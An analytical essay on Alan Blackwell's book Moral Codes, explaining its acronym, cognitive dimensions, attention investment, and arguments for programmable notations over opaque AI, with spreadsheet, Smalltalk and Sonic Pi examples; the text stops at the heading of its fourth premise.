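# Alan Blackwell's MORAL CODES: the case for programmable notations over opaque AI

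## The book, the acronym and the research behind them

*Moral Codes: Designing Alternatives to AI* is a book by Alan Blackwell, Professor of Interdisciplinary Design in the computer science department at the University of Cambridge. Blackwell argues that people need better programming languages more than they need more artificial intelligence. According to Penguin Random House's description, people decades ago expected computers to take over the drudgery, but humans still do the boring jobs while AI researchers have built software for the creative tasks that humans were looking forward to. Blackwell blames a flaw in AI's research agenda and wants better ways for people to tell computers what to do.

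According to the biography for the launch of *Moral Codes* (2024), Blackwell trained as a control engineer. In 1983 he built his first visual programming language, in which diagrams replace some or all of the text, to specify how a cement batching plant in his home town of Wellington should run. He later worked on a language for expert systems, which are programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. Emergency response systems written in it run on the trains of two London Underground lines. In 1995 he gave his first conference keynote on language design, and realised afterwards that he knew nothing about what makes one programming language more usable than another. So he left Hitachi, where he was leading the design of languages for non-programmers, and took a PhD at the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge with Thomas Green, who worked on the psychology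 of programming. Blackwell's *Coding or AI* (2022) describes a central concern of that field as giving users more control, so that they can explain to computers what they actually want.

The full text of *Moral Codes* was free online before the book was in print. Willard McCarty (2023) pointed readers to it in a notice, also titled *Moral Codes*, on the Humanist mailing list for digital humanities scholars. He also reported that MIT Press planned to publish print and open-access electronic editions in 2024. The paperback came out on 6 August 2024.

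The podcast page *Alan F. Blackwell, "Moral Codes"* from the New Books Network gives the book's thesis as "less AI and better programming languages". Blackwell still sees a use for AI in programming. One of the book's fifteen chapters is titled "How Can Stochastic Parrots Help Us Code?", after a critics' nickname for the models behind chatbots, and his 2022 essay ends by predicting a bright future for machine learning as an aid to programming.

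MORAL CODES is also an acronym, with two published wordings. In the 2023 notice it stands for More Open Representations, Accessible to Learning, with Control Over Digital Expression. The Penguin Random House text has More Open Representations, Access to Learning, and Control Over Digital Expression, and shortens the acronym to MORAL CODE, which is what the initials spell in both versions. In the 2023 wording, the representations should be open, people should be able to learn them, and control should come with them. The publisher's wording lists separate goods, and "access to learning", read alone, could be read as being about schools. The 2023 wording is therefore the better guide to what Blackwell wants from software design.

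### The basic terms

According to McCarty's notice, the book's central argument is that all software systems, including AI systems, are representations. A representation is anything in software that stands for something else, as a table stands for a household budget.

A notation is a system of visible marks with agreed meanings. A musical score is one, and so is the spreadsheet formula =B2*C2, which multiplies the price in one cell by the quantity in another. In *Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts*, a tutorial for software designers, Green and Blackwell (1998) count even the digits on a telephone keypad as a notation, because a person dialing builds a number out of them.

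End-user programming means writing instructions for a computer for one's own use, without being a professional programmer. The usual example is putting formulas into a budget spreadsheet, which determine what will happen to figures that do not exist yet. In *First Steps in Programming* (2002), Blackwell broadens the idea by proposing to regard every computer user as a potential programmer. He takes seriously the people who say they are "programming" a video recorder or a boiler. They have given up direct manipulation, where each action has a single, immediately visible effect, and instead use some notation to specify what should happen later or in cases that are not in front of them.

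Blackwell's example of the keyboard macro, a stored sequence of keystrokes that can be replayed, shows why this is harder than it looks. If a user recording a macro moves the cursor to the end of a line by pressing the right arrow repeatedly, the macro will work on that line but fail on lines of a different length. The "end of line" key works on all of them. To choose it, the user has to think about lines that are not on the screen. Blackwell already considers this programming, because the user has worked out a requirement, allowed for variation and avoided a bug.

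A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person can read. Many email programs include both kinds of software. A user can write a rule that moves every message with "invoice" in the subject line to a folder. If a message goes missing, the user can read the rule, see what happened and correct it. A spam filter trained on millions of messages that people marked as junk has no such rule to read.

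A language model is a system trained to predict text. A simple one produces the suggestions above a phone's keyboard. Blackwell's 2022 essay describes it as a dictionary with perhaps a few hints about which common word might come next, and the phone offers the least surprising candidate. Large language models learn from vastly more text and can continue for whole paragraphs. They can also produce program code, since code is text. Their output is partly random, and programmers adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. Less expected words appear more often at higher temperatures.

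Blackwell uses "control" to mean a user's power over their own software, whereas AI safety researchers often use the word for keeping dangerous AI systems contained. According to McCarty, Blackwell argues that computers are of practical use only if people can give them instructions, understand what they are doing and change them on their own terms.

### Cognitive dimensions

A call for better programming languages needs some account of what "better" means. In a 2022 essay, Blackwell names two theories as the common basis of his work on programming and machine learning. The older is Green's theory of cognitive dimensions. In *Cognitive Dimensions of Notations* (1989), Green defined these as features of computer languages considered purely as notations, whatever the languages are for. By 1998 there were about thirteen. Green and Blackwell offer them as tools for discussion, not precise measurement,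 that name problems users have often noticed but never put into words.

Viscosity is the amount of work needed to make a small change. Suppose a writer decides to make all 40 headings in a document blue. This takes 40 edits if each heading was formatted by hand, but only one if they all share a style. Green and Blackwell call the first situation repetition viscosity. They distinguish it from knock-on viscosity, where one change makes further changes necessary. For example, adding a figure near the front of a document means correcting every later figure number, the cross-references and the list of figures.

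Green and Blackwell apply the dimensions to a whole system, meaning the marks, the tools for editing them and the medium that holds them, because the notation alone does not determine how viscous the work is. Figure numbers, for example, are a nuisance to change on a typewriter but no trouble in a word processor that renumbers them automatically.

Visibility is how easily a person can see the parts they need. The tutorial's example is a British Telecom fax machine, which Green and Blackwell thought rather nicely designed. To check its stored call-back number, the owner followed seven instructions from the manual, scrolling through nested menus on a display that showed one item at a time. This could take a dozen or more button presses, enough to discourage many people from checking. The menus did keep the machine free of clutter and special-purpose keys.

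A hidden dependency is a link between two components that is not fully visible. A spreadsheet cell containing =B2*C2 shows which cells it uses, but B2, which holds the price of apples, shows only the price. Someone who changes it gets no sign that a total elsewhere will also change. The tutorial tentatively connects hidden dependencies with the very high rate of errors in spreadsheets, perhaps because people hope for the best instead of tracing every consequence. By 1998, spreadsheet makers had already added tools that highlight the cells depending on a given cell, but comparing the links of two cells was still awkward.

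Improving a system on one of these dimensions usually makes it worse on another. The shared heading style that saved 39 edits also created a hidden dependency, because changing the style will also change a forgotten heading in an appendix. Green and Blackwell compare this to a fixed mass of gas, whose volume is determined once an engineer has chosen its temperature and pressure.

The right trade-off depends on what the person is doing. High viscosity is acceptable for someone copying finished material into a system, but harmful for someone revising a design or still searching for one. Designers of safety-critical systems may even want it, since it limits the damage from accidental actions. The tutorial also warns against rushing to eliminate hidden dependencies. Spreadsheets have many of them but are still very popular, partly because one-way links make it quick to try something out.

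This limits Blackwell's thesis, as he had stated himself in 2002 when he wrote that no notation is ideal for any programming situation and that designs are only more or less suited to what people are doing. Anyone calling for better programming languages therefore has to specify which activity they would be better for. A language that suits the engineers of a cement plant may poorly suit a musician who wants to change the tune halfway through.

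### Attention investment

Cognitive dimensions help to explain why people find a notation hard to use, but they are less help in explaining why many people never start. Blackwell and Green introduced a second idea in *Investment of Attention as an Analytic Approach to Cognitive Dimensions* (1999), and Blackwell developed it into a model in his 2002 paper. The model treats the choice between doing a task by hand and automating it as an investment decision, measured in concentration instead of money.

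Blackwell measures cost, investment and pay-off in attention units, roughly the amount of concentration multiplied by the time it lasts. Cost is the attention needed to get the work done. Investment is attention spent in the hope of a reward, such as the effort of writing a program. The pay-off is the future cost that the program saves. Risk is the probability that the investment produces no pay-off, or leaves the user with extra work. The model excludes money, such as the price of the software.

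The following illustration uses invented numbers and lets a second of work stand for a unit of attention. Someone has 200 files to rename. By hand each takes 5 seconds, so the job costs 1,000 seconds. A script, meaning a short program, would take 600 seconds to write and fails one time in five, in which case the person does the whole job by hand after all. The expected cost of trying the script is:

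600 + (0.2 × 1,000) = 800 seconds

On average the script saves 200 seconds. If *p* is the risk of failure, the script is worth writing when 600 + 1,000*p* is less than 1,000, so when *p* is below 0.4. Above a 40% risk, renaming the files by hand is faster on average.

Blackwell's definition of risk also covers failures that make things worse. If a faulty script scrambles the names, and fixing them takes 300 seconds before the manual work can begin, a failure adds 1,300 seconds of work and the break-even risk drops from 40% to about 31%. A better notation raises the break-even risk. If the script took 300 seconds to write and failures did no extra damage, it would be worth trying at any risk below 70%.

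A language designer can therefore get more people to automate their work by making programs quicker to write or less likely to go wrong. The designer can use the cognitive dimensions to look for improvements. Hidden dependencies make unpleasant surprises more likely, and when visibility is poor, it takes more effort to check a program before running it.

Real users do not know these numbers in advance, and finding them out, which Blackwell calls prospecting, also takes attention. He built prospecting into a computer simulation of a person correcting a repeated spelling mistake in a document. The simulated user can step through the text and fix each error, which is tedious but safe, or run a search-and-replace, which is quicker but may alter correct words or miss a misspelling that begins with a capital. At the start the simulated user does not know how often the error occurs, so it scans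 some text or looks at the scrollbar to judge the document's length. At each point the simulation takes whichever step has the best expected return, whether gathering more information or getting on with the corrections. It can also abandon a strategy that begins to look too laborious or too risky.

Blackwell reports that the simulation reproduced a range of observed user behaviour. This is modest support for the model, since he tested it on this one small task. He considered larger programming jobs impractical to simulate, and for those he offers the model as broad advice to designers.

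The model does offer a different view of people who do not program. Blackwell's example is someone who stays up late to press "record" on the video recorder because they are not sure the timer will work or cannot be bothered to learn it. This can be a sensible decision given what the person knows about video recorders, though an experienced programmer may find it irrational. It is not evidence that the person lacks the ability to program. In the simulation, users' choices depend on their past experience, and there is no separate class of people who are incapable of programming. If that is right, better languages could reach many people who have never thought of themselves as programmers.

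But the same calculation applies to any way of automating a task, not only to notations. If a learned system could rename the 200 files with less effort and less risk than a script, it would be the better choice under attention investment. Blackwell's preference for code must therefore rest on risks that do not show up in a single renaming job, or on something other than saved effort.

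## What each phrase of the acronym asks of software

The three phrases in the acronym name what Blackwell wants from software besides saving effort. The scholar Christopher Newfield, quoted in a note about the book on Stephen Downes's education website, explains them in terms of information. Open representations let people exchange it, access to learning lets them acquire it, and control over digital expression lets them express it. This explanation is easy to remember but general enough to describe a public library, so each phrase needs a narrower meaning for software.

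### More Open Representations

A representation is open when the people who use the software can see and edit what determines its behaviour. A small payroll spreadsheet passes this test:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Hours | Rate | Total |
| **2** | 38 | 20 | 760 |
| **3** | 45 | 20 | 900 |

Cell C3 displays 900 but holds the formula `=A3*B3`, which anyone can read by clicking on the cell. Suppose the employer now agrees to pay half as much again for every hour above 40. The payroll clerk changes the formula to:

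`=A3*B3+MAX(0,A3-40)*B3*0.5`

The new part of the formula adds half the hourly rate for each hour above 40, or zero if there are none. The total in C3 rises to 950: 900 for the 45 hours plus 5 × 10 for the overtime. The matching formula in row 2 still gives 760. The clerk did not need the spreadsheet's manufacturer to make the change, and an employee who doubts the total can check the rule.

This differs from open source, in which a program's authors publish its source code and license others to change it. Microsoft does not publish Excel's source code, yet the pay rule in an Excel sheet is open to anyone who has the file. A payroll program could be open source but still closed to the clerk in practice, if changing the overtime rule meant finding the right lines among thousands and rebuilding the program.

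A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to compute its output. People who download them can run the model without the company that made it, and can train it further. But there is no single weight for overtime that a clerk could look up and change from 0.5 to 1.

Some tools try to explain a model's output after the fact, for example by stating that hours worked had the most influence on a predicted wage. Unlike editing the formula, editing this explanation doesn't change what people are paid. The explanation may also be wrong. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, based on surveys and interviews with 59 builders who have expertise in transparency, found low confidence in existing explanation tools. It recommends considering interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow, wherever people must be able to trace a decision.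 A short list of rules that an algorithm extracted from data could therefore count as open, even though nobody wrote it.

Even a rule that a person wrote can be unreadable. Timothy Lethbridge (2021) points out that a single Excel formula can run over many lines, with no indentation to show its structure, and that a sheet may be full of such formulas. Anyone can click on a cell to see its formula, but this is little help to a clerk who can't follow it.

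Spreadsheet users can change their own formulas but not the spreadsheet program. Smalltalk, which Alan Kay and colleagues developed at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in the 1970s, let users inspect and alter the system itself while it was running. Kay wanted it for the Dynabook, a notebook-sized computer for children. *Interactive Programming*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, reproduces a sketch from Kay's 1972 essay in which two nine-year-olds connect their Dynabooks, play a game and reprogram its logic.

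In *The Early History Of Smalltalk*, Kay compares the parts of such a system to biological cells that interact only through messages. Programmers call these parts objects. In a space game, for example, each ship could be an object with its own procedure for moving, which it runs when it receives the message "move". A child can open the procedure and halve the speed, and the ship will move more slowly the next time it receives the message. The windows and editing tools are objects too, so the child can inspect them in the same way. Rebuilt versions of early Smalltalk run in today's web browsers, where visitors can still inspect how they work.

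Blackwell's chapter on the system is titled "Lessons from Smalltalk: Moral Code before Machine Learning" (Penguin Random House contents list), so he counts Smalltalk as moral code. Smalltalk proves that openness on this scale was technically possible about half a century ago, but it did not become the normal way to use a computer. Maxwell (2006) recounts in *Tracing the Dynabook* that Kay's research led to the graphical interface and object-oriented programming, which both came to dominate computing, while people largely forgot the educational vision behind them. Most users got graphical interfaces but could not inspect the software underneath.

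### Accessible to Learning

An open rule is of little use to someone who cannot read it. *How Notations Evolve* (Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that about a third of people in the United States and Germany have low literacy even in data visualizations. Software is accessible to learning when using it leads people by steps to greater skill. Kay had the same aim. In *Microelectronics and the Personal Computer*, he reasoned that designers could hardly anticipate the needs of such varied users, so nonexperts would almost certainly have to do some programming themselves, and the interface therefore had to be a place where they could learn.

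The payroll sheet offers such steps. A beginner can use it as a plain table, and then try `=A2*B2`. Later, expecting the overtime threshold to change, the clerk types 40 into the empty cell E1 and refers to it in the formula for row 2:

`=A2*B2+MAX(0,A2-E1)*B2*0.5`

Copying this formula down to row 3 gives the wrong result because the program shifts every reference down by one row. A2 correctly becomes A3, but E1 becomes E2, which is empty. The program treats the empty cell as zero, counts all 45 hours as overtime and displays 1,350 instead of 950. Writing `$E$1` fixes this because the dollar signs hold the reference in place. By then the clerk has learned to separate values that vary from case to case from those that apply to every case, a basic idea in programming. The spreadsheet could make this easier to learn, though, since it gives no warning that 1,350 is wrong.

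Accessibility to learning can conflict with ease of use. Blackwell describes meeting a specialist who adjusts top cellists' instruments by moving small internal components. The specialist could make a cello sound reliably beautiful even when Blackwell, a bass player, played it. Professionals want the opposite adjustment because they need an instrument that can surprise an audience at the moment they choose. A violin offers experts a huge range of sounds, but beginners mostly get unpleasant noises from it. Software that is accessible to learning would have the violin's range without making the first year so unpleasant.

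Advait Sarkar (2023), in *Should Computers Be Easy To Use?*, argues that software designers have given ease too much weight. One widely used questionnaire for evaluating software includes a question on whether most people would learn to use a system very quickly. But software that is easy at first may limit what people can eventually do with it. Mathematicians once wrote out their reasoning in ordinary sentences. Algebraic notation was harder to start with but made later work far easier. Researchers on text entry have similarly proposed judging a system more by how fast people improve with practice than by how well they do at first.

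Sarkar blames the market for much of this. Suppose two companies sell video editors, and customers try each for ten minutes before buying. A company that designs for those ten minutes will take sales from one that designs for ten years of use, so both end up designing for the trial, even if everyone would be better off otherwise. Constant updates make this worse because a feature someone spent a week learning may change or disappear. In terms of attention investment, updates raise the risk that the effort of learning will be wasted.

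For software that people use intensively throughout their careers, Sarkar proposes "negotiated complexity". Designers and experienced users would agree over time on how much learning a given amount of power justifies, assuming that people are willing to spend months or years learning.

Blackwell's book has chapters on two approaches meant to spare users this effort. Flat design is the fashion for screens without the drop shadows and imitation depth of 1990s interfaces. According to De Programmatica Ipsum's *Skeuomorphism*, researchers cannot reliably determine whether flat interfaces are more or less effective. Either way, a flat button and a shaded one give the same command, and neither lets the user define a new command. Sarkar similarly complains that graphical interfaces in general made computers usable, but anyone who wanted a new behaviour still needed a programmer.

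No-code tools let people define new behaviour, usually by arranging boxes or filling in forms, and low-code tools add a small amount of written code. *No-code, no thought*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientist Tomas Petricek, quotes a similar promise from a 1957 brochure, which said that FLOW-MATIC, Grace Hopper's predecessor to COBOL, would virtually eliminate the customer's "coding load". At the time, coding meant tediously transcribing a program into instructions close to the machine's own. FLOW-MATIC replaced that with a more readable notation that people would now call code. The boxes and arrows of a no-code tool are also a notation with rules to learn. Lethbridge reports that people using low-code platforms commonly end up writing far more code, and more complex code, than the platform's designers probably expected, and then struggle to maintain it. If the tool has taught them nothing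 about programming, they are unprepared for that work.

The obvious objection is that most people do not want to program. Downes quotes a passage arguing that programming skills are unlikely to spread among Americans, most of whom do not finish a single book in a year, but that people had better try anyway. Designers have long held a similar view of users. Sarkar cites influential work from the 1980s and 1990s that found people would rather tinker than read instructions, including a paper titled *Nobody Reads Documentation*.

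One reply is to make tools gradual. Petricek's essay praises systems that reveal their features level by level, so that beginners are not overwhelmed and people who want more can continue in the same environment. HyperCard, Apple's 1987 program for making linked cards, worked this way, with levels running from browsing to writing scripts. Blackwell and a colleague, Stead, also studied a gradual tool, DrawBridge, which Sarkar mentions among systems that lead learners through increasingly abstract representations.

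Sarkar is suspicious of gradualism, however, because designers often take it to mean giving users the least information and power they need at each stage. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Sarkar's criticism applies to tools that lock the next level until the designer thinks the user is ready. A payroll spreadsheet that lets a beginner ignore formulas is gradual too, but the beginner can open a formula on the first day.

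Sarkar also doubts that people are so unwilling to learn. He points to tutors on TikTok and Instagram who teach Excel and Photoshop in short videos, some to millions of followers. Viewers come across these videos while scrolling, so they are probably not looking for help with a specific task. This is good evidence of curiosity, but much weaker evidence that people will put in the months of practice that negotiated complexity requires, since following an account takes only one tap.

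Another reply is that people may be rejecting bad notations rather than programming. In a paper on notation from Charles Babbage to AI, Blackwell cites a nineteenth-century precedent. Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, berated his contemporaries for failing to appreciate a system of notation he had invented. The engineer Franz Reuleaux answered that the fault lay with the notation, not the public.

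The case for open and learnable software does not depend on most people wanting to program, and these replies do not show that they ever will. In an office of twenty, one person who can change the overtime formula and a few who can read it are enough to protect everyone's pay. Blackwell needs programming to be open to anyone who wants to do it, and he needs that group to be much larger than the current profession.

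### Control Over Digital Expression

People have control over digital expression when they can use software to say what they mean in a form they choose. According to New Books Network, Blackwell is criticizing strict word counts that constrain conversations, and likes and emojis that infantilize them. This kind of control is separate from freedom of speech, because a website could permit every opinion but let people express them only by clicking a heart-shaped button.

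Information theory, which Blackwell uses in his 2022 essay on creativity, gives a rough measure of how little such a button can convey. Claude Shannon, who founded the theory, measured information by how much of a message the receiver could not predict. A like button has two states, so it conveys at most one bit. A row of six reactions has seven states, counting no reaction, and conveys at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. One freely chosen letter of the alphabet can convey up to 4.7 bits. These figures depend on the number of possible messages, not their value. A like from an estranged brother may mean a great deal, although he cannot use the button to explain why he pressed it.

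Limits are not bad in themselves. A poet may write better because of the strict form of a haiku. But the poet can switch to a sonnet, while someone posting on a site with a fixed word limit has to accept it or leave the site.

Blackwell's best example of control comes from music. Live coders write programs on stage that generate music while the audience listens or, in a nightclub, dances. Sam Aaron created Sonic Pi, a popular language for this, while working in Blackwell's research group. The two agreed that it would need a random function. A little randomness makes a repeated drumbeat sound less robotic and can also produce tunes. A program might start on one note of the C major scale and step up or down at random, occasionally jumping two notes or adding a black key.

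After a year or two of performing with Sonic Pi and talking to the musicians and school students who used it, Aaron noticed that these tunes soon became boring. Worse, the program occasionally produced something beautiful that the musician could not get back, because running the same code again produced a different tune.

Aaron therefore changed the function so that it gives an unexpected result the first time and the same result whenever the musician asks again. This is easy to do on a computer, where "random" numbers usually come from a calculation that begins with a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. If seed 1 happens to give notes the musician likes, such as E, F, G, E, they can repeat them as a chorus, then try seed 2 when they want something new. The same predictability would make encryption insecure, because an attacker who could repeat the sequence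 could work out the key.

The change also helps answer a criticism of Blackwell's whole approach. In a July 2025 reader review, Kyrill objects that the book expects users to code what they want from a system, although people often do not know their own intentions and most of what they do is unplanned. The point comes from Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions*, a classic study of how people use machines. A Sonic Pi musician, however, does not need to know the tune in advance, only to recognise a good one and be able to keep it, so they can take control after hearing something unexpected. This works because a bad tune does no harm. Blackwell does not want random behaviour in the software that runs a car's cruise control or a nuclear power station, where people have to know what they want before they start.

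### Design principles, and notations that users invent

The book's leading design principle, according to the summary on the bookseller buecher.de, is to prioritise "direct specification of computer behavior". Most social media feeds instead infer what to show from what people watch and click, and Sarkar writes that this leaves users with only the slightest illusion of control. With direct specification, a user could write "show posts from family first, then everything else by date", and change it later. The summary also calls for "usable and controllable modes of abstract representation". The rule about family posts is abstract because it covers posts that nobody has written yet.

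McCarty adds that Blackwell's practical advice focuses on the creative and labour-saving opportunities of new codes, which raises the question of who gets to create them. Aaron could change Sonic Pi's random function because it was his language. Zhang and colleagues observe that even today's most flexible interfaces, including those built on language models, confine people to existing natural and programming languages. To find out how people develop new notations, they compared their histories in music, dance, chemistry, physics and programming, and later added others, such as juggling notation. They identified 33 recurring patterns.

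New notations usually begin as adaptations of familiar ones. SignWriting, a system for writing sign languages, grew out of Valerie Sutton's dance notation, which drew on sheet music. Early versions had a five-line musical staff, which shrank to three lines and then disappeared. Deaf users stacked the symbols vertically to resemble the body, and left out the head where it added nothing to the meaning. In 1984 two Deaf staff members argued that people should write signs as the signer sees them, not as an observer does. Sutton agreed, but ten years of textbooks used the observer's view, and the change took more than four years.

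The authors suggest that software could help people through this process, for example by prompting them to consider whether a new notation can represent an unusual case, or by warning them that a symbol already means something else to its likely readers. These are proposals for tools that no one has tested. The histories come mostly from notations that caught on, so they may be a poor guide to the many that people sketch on whiteboards and soon erase.

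A successful notation can narrow what its users value, which is a problem for control over expression. Sheet music records pitch well but timbre badly, and one scholar whom Zhang and colleagues quote argues that musicologists came to devalue the qualities it could not capture. Being able to extend a notation gives users some protection, but if everyone extends it differently, they can no longer read one another's work. Zhang and colleagues therefore want software to support personal variants that can feed back into the shared version. Programmers have already done this by hand. Some who were unhappy with JavaScript, the main language of web pages, wrote in a variant called CoffeeScript and used a program to translate it into JavaScript. The committee in charge of JavaScript later adopted several of CoffeeScript's features.

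## The argument for notations over learned systems

Someone could accept the goals in all three phrases of the acronym and still hope to achieve them with a learned system. If a computer understood plain English, the payroll clerk would not have to write the overtime formula. Blackwell argues against relying on such a computer throughout the book and in several papers. His argument has four premises, one about notations and three about AI.

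### Premise 1: A notation may serve users better than ordinary language

Most people would agree that users should be able to instruct, understand and change their computers, but they disagree about how. Researchers in natural language processing try to make computers understand the way people talk to each other. In his 2022 essay, Blackwell tentatively suggests that an artificial language "might be a more effective design approach in the longer term".

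Suppose a shopkeeper decides to give members "£5 off, and 10% off orders over £50". A member orders goods worth £52. If the £5 comes off first, the order drops to £47 and no longer qualifies for the 10%. If the 10% comes off first, the member pays £41.80. The sentence allows both readings. With the value of the order in A2, this formula allows only the cheaper one:

`=IF(A2>50,A2*0.9,A2)-5`

The shopkeeper can now see what the computer will do, and a bookkeeper who disagrees can point to the part that is wrong. But to write the formula, the shopkeeper must also answer a question they may never have considered.

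Suchman's objection applies here. Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, watched pairs of people struggle with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each kind of job, and it treated whatever the users did as a step in that plan. Because it could detect only a few of their actions, it sometimes gave advice for the wrong situation. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman concluded that people do not carry out plans the way a computer carries out a program. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water relies on skill and responds to the current. On this view, using a notation requires people to specify what they do not yet know.

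Live coding largely escapes this objection because musicians can keep a tune they found by luck, and because each change they make to the program can depend on how the last one sounded. The shopkeeper can work in the same way, by copying the formula down a column of last month's orders, noticing a member who would have paid £41.80 for £52 of goods, and deciding that this is too generous. Two of Green's cognitive dimensions apply here. Premature commitment is having to make a decision before the necessary information is available, and progressive evaluation is being able to check unfinished work. A notation that limits the first and supports the second lets people find out what they want by editing.

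Blackwell could give this reply, but he does not do so in the 2022 essay, where he discusses live coding as a source of surprise. The reply is also limited, because step-by-step editing helps people write a rule but does not help them supervise it afterwards. Someone can safely try out a discount on last month's orders, but a rule that charges customers overnight will apply to cases that nobody is watching.

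Suchman's argument also gives some support to computers that converse, since people in conversation correct misunderstandings as they go. The advantage of a notation is that after ten corrections a formula still contains the whole rule in one line, while a conversation contains a request and ten amendments, some of which may cancel others. Blackwell considered the text prompts used with image generators in 2022 "woefully inadequate as a programming notation".

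### Premise 2: AI represents human beings, so it is closer to literature than to engineering

A payroll sheet represents hours and wages, whereas the aim of AI, in McCarty's summary of the book, has been to represent people. This puts AI in the tradition of Pygmalion's statue, Frankenstein's creature and the clockwork figures of the eighteenth century. People will always find such works fascinating, but Blackwell thinks it is a mistake to regard them as engineering.

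*Two cultures of interdisciplinarity* (Blackwell, 2025) describes a related criticism by Philip Agre, who studied at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s. Programmers choose the names of their functions, and in compiled software those names do not affect what the program does. A researcher could call a function `understand_story` and then publish a paper about a program that understands stories, even though the program would run the same if the function were called `f17`. Agre worried that researchers were using such labels to support philosophical claims they could not justify.

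In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a computer passes if someone exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. Blackwell jokes in a 2022 essay that there are two ways to pass. The hard way is to make computers more intelligent, and the easy way is to build software, businesses and social networks that make people act more stupidly. The joke has a sound basis, because the test compares computers with people, and a change in either can make them harder to tell apart. A call-centre worker who may only read from a script is hard to tell from a chatbot, even a bad one.

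Blackwell later tried a small experiment of this kind, which he recounts in *Re:Generating the Tools of Knowledge* (2024). When a fairly new academic publisher invited him to join an editorial board or edit a special issue, he replied with a proposal written by a language model, which he attributed to a "friend" who might be willing to serve as an editor. The publisher responded enthusiastically and asked him to introduce the friend. After he explained, the publisher apparently dropped him from its mailing list. One publisher's response is weak evidence about people in general, but it illustrates how much a machine's success can depend on the judge's inattention.

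In the same draft, however, Blackwell says that recent advances have "largely met" Turing's challenge. Human stupidity can't be the whole explanation, because few people would expect a 1960s chatbot to fool today's judges as often as current ones do. Better machines must account for much of the change.

Many learned systems don't imitate people, which is a bigger problem for the premise. A weather model trained on past measurements predicts tomorrow's temperature, and its prediction can be checked against a thermometer reading. Blackwell gives part of an answer in *Objective Functions, Deep Learning and Random Forests* (2017). Training needs an objective function, a numerical score for how well a model fits the known answers. Those answers often come from workers who label thousands of photographs with words such as "horse" or "fish". A system that then recognises horses is reproducing the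 workers' judgements, and Blackwell says its performance "appears human because it is human".

Blackwell makes the same point about text with a question he typed into Google, "Why does Juliet die?" Google returned a sensible sentence about Romeo and the poison. Written out as a dialogue, the exchange made Google appear to pass the Turing Test, but the sentence came from a web page that a person had written. Blackwell had also helped by leaving out the Google logo and an irrelevant advertisement. The sociologists Harry Collins and Martin Kusch had described how users repair a machine's shortcomings without noticing and then credit the machine with the result. The example is dated because language models now compose new sentences, so we can no longer explain their success by saying that a person wrote the exact answer.

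Unlike labelled photographs, some examples in Blackwell's own paper don't need people to supply the correct answers. For a system that predicts tomorrow's share price, the answer comes from the next day's market, and in board games the rules determine who has won. He claims only that the known answers can "usually" be traced to people's judgements. In his 2022 essay he also discusses a move that the program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol, the 37th in their Go game. Apparently no professional player or commentator had considered it, so AlphaGo was not simply copying what an expert would have done.

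Premise 2 is therefore plausible for chatbots but false for AI in general. McCarty calls "this kind of AI" a work of literature, which is compatible with the narrower claim about chatbots. But that claim gives no reason to prefer a notation to a weather model. The contrast with engineering is overstated even for systems that represent people, since engineers use crash-test dummies, which represent people, to make cars safer.

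### Premise 3: A language model's output is predictable or random, so it carries no message of its own

Blackwell bases this premise on Shannon's measure of information. If the receiver expected a word with probability *p*, the word carries this many bits:

log₂(1/*p*)

A word with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. A word with probability 1/1,024, or 1/2¹⁰, carries 10 bits, the same as ten heads in a row. A word the receiver was certain would come carries none. Blackwell points out that someone who receives the same email twice learns nothing from the second copy, though it would inform a different person.

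The temperature setting works by changing the odds before the program draws the next word. At temperature *T*, the program raises the probability of each possible word to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the model allows only three continuations:

| Temperature | "mat" | "sofa" | "moon" | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
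| 0.5 | 96% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 0.26 bits |
| 1 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 0.87 bits |
| 2 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 1.34 bits |

At a temperature near zero, the program writes "mat" almost every time. At temperature 2, it writes "moon" about once in seven or eight attempts.

Blackwell experimented with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, on a model trained on ten years of his own academic papers. At low temperatures, the output came close to plagiarising him. At higher ones, it had odd twists and gaps in logic, and sometimes combined his ideas in ways he had not thought of. He concludes that the predictable part of a model's output repeats what people have already written, and the surprising part comes from a random number generator. A reader may enjoy a chatbot's randomised output, he writes, but there is "literally nobody sending you a message". The message comes from the person who picks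 one of the suggestions and uses it to say something.

However, people can still learn something from a result that is fully determined. Multiplying 7,319 by 4,826 always gives 35,321,494. But for someone who knows only that the answer has eight digits, and considers every eight-digit number equally likely, it carries log₂(90,000,000), or about 26 bits, of information. Someone who also notices that it must end in 4, because 9 × 6 is 54, gets about 23 bits, and someone who has already worked it out gets none.

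How predictable a message is depends on who receives it. Blackwell's example of the repeated email relies on this, but he does not apply it consistently to language models. He writes that their output can surprise only people who have not spent much time on the internet. But no reader has seen more than a tiny part of a large model's training data. The model may give a high probability to a sentence that the reader would never have guessed, and that sentence may also be true and useful.

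The claim that nobody is sending a message survives this objection, but it does not come from Shannon's theory, although Blackwell says the theory can describe it. Shannon set meaning aside, and by his measure a page of random letters carries more information than prose of the same length. Blackwell needs the philosophical claim that a message requires someone who intends to say something. Many people would accept that, but it also implies that a calculator or a spreadsheet total sends no message, so the premise does not favour notations over learned systems.

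It does count against treating the model as an author. Blackwell does not discuss the multiplication case in the essay, but he could reply that he meant to deny only authorship. That reply would fit his attitude to language models, which he looks forward to using to save himself typing.

A model's predictable text also differs from a calculator's answer because other people wrote what the model learned from. When Blackwell typed "It is a tr" into Google, it offered "It is a truth universally acknowledged" without mentioning Jane Austen. He compares a system that generates text or music to a television showing a Beethoven concert from the Albert Hall. The orchestra exists, but it is playing somewhere else. On this view, the output does carry messages from people the user cannot see.

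### Premise 4: Opaque systems move power to companies and carry their makers' assumptions

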